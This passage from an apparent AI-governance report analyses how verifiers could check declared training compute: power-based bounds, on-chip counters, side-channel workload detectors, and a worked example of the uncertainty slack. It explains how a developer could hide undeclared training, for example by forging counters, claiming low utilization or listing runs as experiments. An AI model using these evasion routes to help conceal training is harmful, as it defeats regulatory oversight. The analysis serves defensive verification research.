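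The first part of the energy limit exists because the verifier must accept any reading that honest work could have produced. It must allow for declared work at 2.19 picojoules per operation, so if the work actually used 1.10, the difference could have powered hidden work. With hidden work at 0.51 picojoules per operation, a background uncertainty of 41 watts and a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, the worst case occurs at h = 0.42. The energy limit is then 0.90 + 0.26 = 1.16. The time limit is also 1.16, since 8-bit operations run at twice the speed of 16-bit ones.

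A verifier with only a power meter could therefore miss more work than the chip could do in its declared format over the whole period. This is an upper bound, because a single job may not be able to reach all the extremes at once. In a demonstration, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without raising total energy above what an honest run could use.

Further information narrows the range considerably. The last column below applies their formula to the run of 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilization, assuming its chips have the A100's proportions and do no recomputation.

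| What the verifier knows, each row adding to the one above | Worst case, as a share of capacity | Hidden operations that fit beside the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Power and the declared number format | 1.16 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| A realistic minimum energy cost for hidden work | 0.071 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
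| A narrower range for background power | 0.059 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

The second row can't be achieved today. Kimpson and colleagues know of no deployable way for an outsider to confirm the clock speed, though an antenna near the rack might eventually do it. Without a confirmed clock speed, re-running the work barely helps, and the worst case stays at about 1. The third row depends on an assumption about what the developer is hiding. They based it on two versions of one layer from a language model and caution that other useful work might use less energy.

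Even with all this information, the undetected work could amount to 12 percent of the declared run. The measurements come from a single chip model and were taken with the chip's own power sensor. A data centre's meters would also measure the power used for cooling and lost in conversion.

### A power-based estimator on two old chips

Workloads are much easier to measure when the operator is honest. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) predicts an H100 server's power draw from the FLOP it performs, rather than the reverse. Its mean error was 11.5 percent, compared with 27 to 37 percent for estimates based on the manufacturer's rated power.

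A 2026 experiment tested estimating FLOP from power, as a verifier would need to do, on a machine with two Nvidia V100s. The estimator used the chips' power readings, their memory activity and the traffic between them, but had no access to the training code. The experiment covered 88 small language-model training workloads. Each of 200 random splits used two thirds of the workloads to calibrate the estimator and the rest to test it.

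A linear formula using all three signals had a median error of 15.1 percent. Dropping memory and traffic lowered the error to 12.9 percent, and a small neural network using all three signals lowered it to 10.4 percent. Deliberate interference with the workloads raised the error considerably.

The honest result looks better than Kimpson and colleagues' bounds would suggest, but its workloads were far more alike than theirs. Every one was language-model training that kept the chips busy at least 80 percent of the time. They also all used the same 16-bit number format, although number format was the largest source of variation on the A100.

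The experiment was also much smaller than a data centre. It used two V100s, each with 16 gigabytes of memory and a 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Meta's 16,384 H100s had about 65,000 times the combined peak. The experiment also couldn't reproduce Meta's network between servers, the pipeline that left some chips waiting, or the hardware failures every few hours. Adding chips wouldn't necessarily average out the error either. If the estimator is wrong about how much energy a particular model uses, the error is the same on every chip that trains it. An error of 10.4 percent on Llama 3.1 405B would be about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 40 percent of the EU threshold.

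### Counting operations inside the chip

The chips can report their activity more directly. Pedersen and colleagues, at Nvidia, use two readings that its data-centre chips already provide. One is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, are working. The other is the clock speed. Their measure is

utilization = share of active cycles × (clock speed / maximum clock speed)

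This needs no knowledge of the model and no change to the training software. It counts repeated operations, so it is closer to HFU than to MFU. It also counts padding, because chips process matrices in fixed-size blocks and fill any incomplete block with zeros. For large matrices with convenient dimensions, padding added 2 to 3 percent on average.

Pedersen and colleagues first tested the measure on isolated matrix multiplications, where they knew the exact number of operations. After they corrected for padding, the measure came within two percentage points of the true utilization in at least 95 percent of tests for every chip and number format.

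Agreement was weaker for real training jobs. Across the 608 jobs, which used between 8 and 5,888 H100s, the average difference between the counters and the MFU reported by the training software was 6.2 percentage points. The correlation was 0.53, but it rose to 0.78 when Pedersen and colleagues left out 82 jobs for which the software had miscounted the FLOP.

In one of those jobs, on 288 chips, the software reported an MFU of 54 percent while the counters showed 26 percent. The software's formula overstated the size of the matrices that the experts in a mixture-of-experts model worked on, and correcting this unintentional error lowered the MFU to 18 percent. A verifier who accepted the original figure would have credited the job with about three times the work it did.

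Another case shows how the counters could help with option B. The software calculated an MFU of 26 percent for a video generation model, while the counters showed 34 percent. The difference came from full recomputation, which the software hadn't counted, and including it raised the software's figure to 33 percent. The ratio of 34 to 26 is about 1.3, close to the 4/3 that full recomputation should produce, so a verifier with both figures could have checked the developer's explanation.

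For jobs on 768 chips or more, the average difference was below five percentage points, but MFU was low, so the relative error was larger. On 5,888 chips, for example, a difference of 1.5 points on an MFU of 13.6 percent is a relative error of 11 percent, about the same as the power-based estimator's. The results were better in a month of training on 6,144 GB200s, where the correlation across 174 jobs was 0.98.

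The counters don't record the number format, so the verifier would have to establish it separately, just as with a power meter.

Trust is a bigger obstacle for a treaty. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters. A company can still use the counters to find waste in its own fleet, and a regulator could use them to check a cooperative developer's calculations. To verify a treaty between rival states, the counters would need protection that current chips don't have.

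### Option C: check physical signatures

Under option C, the verifier needs no estimate of efficiency. It checks whether each chip-hour shows the pattern of power or data traffic that the declared job should produce. An honest but slow run still passes if it shows that pattern.

The verifier first has to learn the pattern. Baker and colleagues suggest running the declared job on similar chips under the verifier's control. Scher and Thiergart propose sending an inspector to the developer's data centre to read the code, record the chips' power draw while it runs, and later check only that the power draw still matches.

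Researchers have begun to test whether such patterns are distinctive. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clipped a current probe to one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples. Their classifier separated training, text generation and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models absent from its training data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier for the same purpose on over 100 hours of the chips' own readings. A verifier would have less reason to trust those readings than measurements from a current probe.

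*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested something closer to option C, again on one H200. The detector was trained only on examples of the declared work, which were text generation, reading prompts, and idling. It flagged anything that didn't match. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained hidden training, and wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of the honest samples of text generation and 0.1 percent of those of idling.

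These error rates would be a bigger problem in a data centre. When the detector ran continuously, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 16,384 chips with one probe each would produce about 1,900 false alarms an hour. This projection is very rough, because it is based on a single alarm and most of the 8.8 hours were idle time. Even so, a verifier would clearly need a way to combine alarms before sending anyone to investigate.

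The pattern of honest work can also change. When Kimpson recorded the reference pattern from a few minutes of one day's text generation, the monitor flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. When the reference left out the reading of prompts, the monitor flagged all of it. A developer would have to declare every kind of job it runs, and inspectors would have to record each one over several days. They would also have to supervise the recording and then test the monitor with known training, since a faulty reference can make it miss training without any warning.

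An alarm shows only that the chip did something unlike its declared work. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation. The cause could be an undeclared software update.

The hardest case for compute accounting, undeclared training hidden behind a declared training run, has not been tested. Kimpson's detector looked for training hidden among text generation, but a developer that declares a large pretraining run can legitimately have chips that look like they are training. When training made up only 7 percent of the reference data, the detector stopped flagging any other training of the same kind. To be useful in this case, a signature would have to distinguish one training run from another, on thousands of chips and for models thousands of times larger than the experiment's 168-million-parameter model.

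Better sensors would be expensive too. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard meters can measure a whole data centre's power, but measuring each chip precisely may require redesigning the servers to fit a device between every chip and its power supply.

### Limiting what the unexplained hours could do

A developer that can't explain all its chip-hours might still show that the unexplained ones weren't part of a large training run. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can generate text for users, because sending text requires little data, but it can't efficiently join a large training run, where groups must exchange far more data at every step. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code, and the argument holds whether the chips ran at 5 percent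 of peak or 50.

This wouldn't help verify the hours of a declared pretraining run, because pretraining needs the fast connections. It would also hinder reinforcement learning, because the generating chips regularly receive new parameters. Improvements in training over slow networks could make the limit less effective.

Smaller projects could still run within each group. In a 30-day month, 128 chips provide about 92,000 chip-hours, 23 times the total declared for EngGPT2's post-training.

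## One declared recipe worked from start to finish

Suppose a developer declares a language model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens with 8,000 chips. Each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, close to the 16-bit peak of Nvidia's H100. The declared work is

6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

which is about the size of MAI-Base-1's pretraining. A chip running at its peak does 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the work would take 1.67 million chip-hours at full speed. At an MFU of 60 percent it takes 2.8 million chip-hours, or 14.5 days on the 8,000 chips. At 20 percent it takes 8.3 million, or 43 days. Both figures leave out downtime.

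### Combining the uncertainties

Besides MFU, the verifier is unsure about lost time and the operation count. The evidence on failures and slow machines supports a loss of 5 to 20 percent, or a goodput of 80 to 95 percent. The simple formula leaves out attention, which came to about 6 percent for Llama 3.1 405B. That is slightly more than the industry's own guidance allows. *Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers, accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent.

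| Input | Range | Highest divided by lowest | Share of the combined variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFU | 20 to 60% | 3 | 97% |
| Goodput | 80 to 95% | 1.19 | 2.4% |
| Attention left out of the formula | 0 to 6% | 1.06 | 0.3% |

The simplest way to combine these uncertainties is to assume that all the errors are in the same direction. Multiplying the factors gives 3 × 1.19 × 1.06, or about 3.8. If the recipe was declared truthfully, the fastest run would take 2.9 million chip-hours (15 days) and the slowest 11.0 million (58 days).

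The other way is to treat the errors as independent. A run with an unusually low MFU will then often have ordinary goodput, so the extremes seldom coincide. Because the inputs multiply, the calculation uses their logarithms, which add:

combined factor = exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 1.19)² + (ln 1.06)²)) = 3.05

The range shrinks to between 3.3 and 9.9 million chip-hours, or 17 to 52 days. If each input's range covers 90 percent of honestly declared runs and the logarithms follow a normal distribution, this range also covers 90 percent. The worst-case range would cover about 95 percent.

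*Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) combines the errors in its estimates of training emissions by the same root-sum-of-squares rule, applied to percentages. Percentages and logarithms give nearly the same answer for small errors, but not for the larger errors in MFU. A drop in MFU from 40 to 20 percent doubles the hours, while an equal rise to 60 percent cuts them by only a third.

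Treating the errors as independent suits a forecast of how long an honest developer's run will take, or a database meant to be about right on average. Assuming the worst case is better for a search for hidden work, because a developer with something to hide can deliberately claim low values for both MFU and goodput.

MFU contributes most of the uncertainty either way, so the choice matters less than it seems. Squaring the logarithms gives the largest one nearly all the weight. A verifier who learned the exact goodput and operation count would reduce the statistical factor only from 3.05 to 3. Cutting the MFU factor from 3 to 1.7 would reduce the statistical factor to about 1.8.

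If the recipe could describe a mixture-of-experts model, 20 percent is too high a lower limit for MFU. With a limit of 15 percent, the worst-case factor is 5.0 and the statistical factor is 4.05.

Outside estimates of training compute have similar margins. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, gives a 90 percent interval for each of three confidence levels: within a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident", 10 for "likely", and 31 for "speculative". An estimate whose only assumption is utilization normally counts as "confident". For a run estimated at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, that interval would extend from 2 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, which includes the EU's threshold. The "confident" label also covers figures that developers report directly, so many entries with that label are far more accurate.

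Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, used simulation instead of a formula. They drew each input thousands of times from its own distribution, calculated the cost for each draw, and took the range that held 90 percent of the results. They estimated that their figures for training chip-hours were accurate to within a factor of 3. Simulation is useful when the inputs have differently shaped distributions. They used a normal distribution for utilization and log-normal ones for most other inputs, and the shape affects the central estimate. The midpoint of 20 to 60 percent is 40 percent on an ordinary scale but about 35 percent on a logarithmic one, which changes the estimate for this recipe by about 640,000 chip-hours.

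### Whether the errors are independent

Within a single run, the errors are probably somewhat related. For example, Arcee's brand-new chips lowered both MFU and goodput for Trinity Large. If the two always moved together, the combined factor would approach the worst case of 3.8.

Errors in assumed utilization can also cancel. Utilization appears twice in the emissions formula that Wang and colleagues use. Higher utilization shortens the run but raises power draw in proportion, so the assumed value doesn't change the emissions estimate. This is only approximate for real chips, because their power draw doesn't rise exactly in proportion to utilization. In an estimate of chip-hours, utilization affects only the run time, so the error remains.

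Dependence matters much more across runs. Suppose a developer declares ten runs of this size and the verifier estimates the total. If the MFU errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the factor for the total falls from 3 to about 1.4. If the runs share the same software and chips, the verifier may be wrong about all of them in the same way, and the factor stays at 3.

Published data can't show which is closer to the truth. Only 22 models in Epoch AI's analysis of compute growth had utilization estimates. Among them, utilization rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.0 to 1.2. If that trend is real, a verifier relying on three-year-old runs would assume utilization about 25 percent too low for every developer. The spread of mixture-of-experts models would cause a shared error in the opposite direction. A verifier should therefore assume that errors for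 the same developer are largely shared and won't average out over many declared runs.

### Narrowing the range

More evidence narrows the range, but by uneven amounts. The table uses the worst-case method because the aim is to find hidden work. Slack in chip-hours is the gap between the slowest run the verifier would have to accept and the fastest one possible. Slack in FLOP is the amount of computation that hidden work could do in those hours if it ran as efficiently as the fastest declared run. The ranges below the first row are estimates based on the published cases and assume that the model turns out to be a mixture of experts trained in BF16.

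| What the verifier knows, each row adding to the one above | MFU | Goodput | Honest chip-hours | Slack in chip-hours | Slack in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe and chip type | 20–60% | 80–95% | 2.9–11.0 million | 8.1 million | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Architecture, number format and comparable runs | 15–30% | 80–95% | 6.2–14.7 million | 8.5 million | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| Layout, step times and failure logs | 17–25% | 89–91% | 7.8–11.7 million | 3.9 million | 3.2 × 10^24 |
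| Executed operations, measured to within 10% | 20–24% | 90% | 8.0–9.8 million | 1.8 million | 1.4 × 10^24 |

The declared run is below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic-risk rules, but the compute left unaccounted for is well above it. A developer could declare this run and secretly train a second model that the rules would cover.

**Architecture, number format and comparable runs.** A verifier who knows the architecture can count attention compute exactly. The lower rows add an assumed 6 percent for attention, bringing the total to 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The MFU range comes from other sparse models, which ran at about 15 to 22 percent in real training and reached 32 percent in an Nvidia benchmark under easier conditions.

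This evidence halves the slack in FLOP but leaves slightly more chip-hours in doubt than before, because sparse models are slow and the same percentage error covers more chip-hours. It also corrects a mistake, since with only the recipe and chip type, the verifier would have rejected an honest run that took 13 million chip-hours.

A dense model would have been much easier to check. Llama 3.1 405B ran at 38 to 43 percent utilization and Nvidia's benchmark of the same design reached about 54 percent, so a range of 35 to 55 percent is reasonable. An honest total would then be 3.4 to 6.3 million chip-hours, which leaves a slack of 2.9 million chip-hours, or 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that claimed 20 percent for such a model would need to justify a figure so far below the range.

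This evidence must include the number format. NVIDIA reports a best-case speed of 368 trillion FLOP/s per H100 for DeepSeek-V3 in FP8, which is 37 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak but 19 percent of its 8-bit peak. A verifier who didn't know the format would have to raise the upper limit on utilization from 30 to about 37 percent, which would increase the slack to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Sarkar and colleagues found that the layout alone, or how the developer divides the work among its chips, changed a sparse model's measured MFU by up to a factor of 3.1. That is as large as the whole range from 20 to 60 percent. Almost all of the change came from one ratio, the number of batches that pass through the pipeline in a step divided by the number of pipeline groups. MFU fell sharply as the ratio approached 1 and stopped improving once it reached about 4. A verifier can calculate the ratio from two entries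 in a configuration file.

The result comes from models of up to 18 billion parameters on eight-chip servers with spare memory, so the exact numbers may not apply to other setups. Large models often leave too little spare memory, which can force a developer to use a slower layout. A dishonest developer could also cite the shortage to justify declaring a slow layout while using a fast one.

With the layout, the verifier can also use the MFU predictor that Sarkar and colleagues built. Its average error was 9 to 13 percent. If the errors are normally distributed, 90 percent of them fall within about twice the average, or roughly 25 percent either way at the upper end. A predicted MFU of 20 percent would then mean an actual MFU of 15 to 25 percent, which alone is hardly better than the evidence from comparable runs. But the two kinds of evidence are fairly independent, and together they support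 a range of about 17 to 25 percent.

The predictor may be more useful for ranking layouts. For the two larger models, the five layouts it predicted to be fastest were also the five fastest when measured. The verifier could therefore ask why a developer had chosen a low-ranked layout, even without trusting the predicted MFU.

Step times and failure logs remove most of the uncertainty about goodput. The table assumes they show 90 percent, plus or minus one percentage point for time that nobody itemised. Microsoft's unitemised overhead was larger, at about 2.5 percent of the run. These records reduce the uncertainty about MFU much less, because a run that shares its chips with a hidden job throughout looks the same in them as a run that is just slow.

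**Executed operations.** An independent measurement of executed operations would limit the hidden work directly. The last row assumes that the developer reports 9.8 million chip-hours, which corresponds to 20 percent MFU and 90 percent goodput, and that the verifier knows how much recomputation the run used. If the measurement can be off by 10 percent either way, the verifier has to accept a reading of up to 1.1 times the declared work, and that reading could be as low as 0.9 times the true figure. The chips could therefore have executed up to 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, times the declared operations.

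This is the most optimistic row. The 10 percent is roughly what Nvidia's own counters achieved on large jobs, but a treaty verifier couldn't trust those counters on current chips. The power-based estimator in *Flop around and find out* had a median error of 10.4 percent on two old chips, and a median error understates the problem just as an average error does. If the estimator's errors are normally distributed, the range covering 90 percent of honest runs would be about 25 percent either way, and the hidden work could reach two thirds of the declared work without adding anything to the logs.

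### What the slack could hold

The developer reports an MFU of 20 percent to the verifier who knows only the recipe and the chip type. That is within the accepted range, but the model is dense and could have reached 40 percent. Ignoring downtime, the declared run takes 8.3 million chip-hours at the reported MFU and half that at 40 percent, which would leave 4.2 million chip-hours available for other work.

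| Use of the 4.2 million free chip-hours | Efficiency | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | 40% | 6 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly rollouts | 5% | 7.5 × 10^23 |

The free hours would fit a second pretraining run, but in reinforcement learning they yield only an eighth as many operations.

Even an eighth, or 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, is a lot of compute. Generating a token and then training on it takes about eight operations per active parameter, so this would cover 1.9 trillion tokens with the declared model, nearly a tenth of its pretraining data. Discarded and reprocessed tokens would reduce that total considerably. Beam's record gives a more cautious estimate. Reflection got about 14 rollouts per chip-hour from chips with 2.25 times the peak speed. Adjusted for peak speed alone, that rate would yield about 26 million rollouts from 4.2 million chip-hours, a quarter of Beam's campaign.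 With 50 billion active parameters instead of Beam's 23.4 billion, the total would be closer to 12 million.

The smaller FLOP total is also a poor measure of what the hidden work would achieve. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model that had undergone further training of this kind. With a small amount of extra compute, the score rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before it answered, rather than from training. But Epoch AI judges that, once a strong base model exists, a FLOP spent on reasoning training improves it much more than a FLOP of further pretraining.

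A developer could do this with its declared base model and would only have to conceal the reinforcement learning.

A developer might be able to report its true MFU and still hide the second pretraining run by listing it under "experiments", if the verifier accepts that entry without details. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run, with a median of 2.2. For this recipe, the median leaves 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP for experiments, failed attempts, testing and fine-tuning, which is more than the second run would need. Their evidence comes from older models such as GPT-3 and BLOOM, and the share of compute spent outside the final run may well be larger now.

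Better evidence helps less against hidden reinforcement learning than it appears to in the narrowing table. For the sparse version of the model, step times and failure logs still leave 3.9 million chip-hours in doubt, almost as many as in the example above. At 5 percent utilization, those hours would be enough for 7 × 10^23 FLOP of rollouts and training, or 11 percent of the declared work. A measurement of executed operations with a 10 percent error tolerance would probably not detect this work. The limit of 1.8 million chip-hours in the table's last row applies only if the hidden work is as efficient as pretraining, but for rollouts the limit remains 3.9 million. Counting operations more precisely would help, but a verifier worried about reinforcement learning might gain more from sensors that can tell text generation from training. Researchers have so far tested such sensors only on single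 chips.
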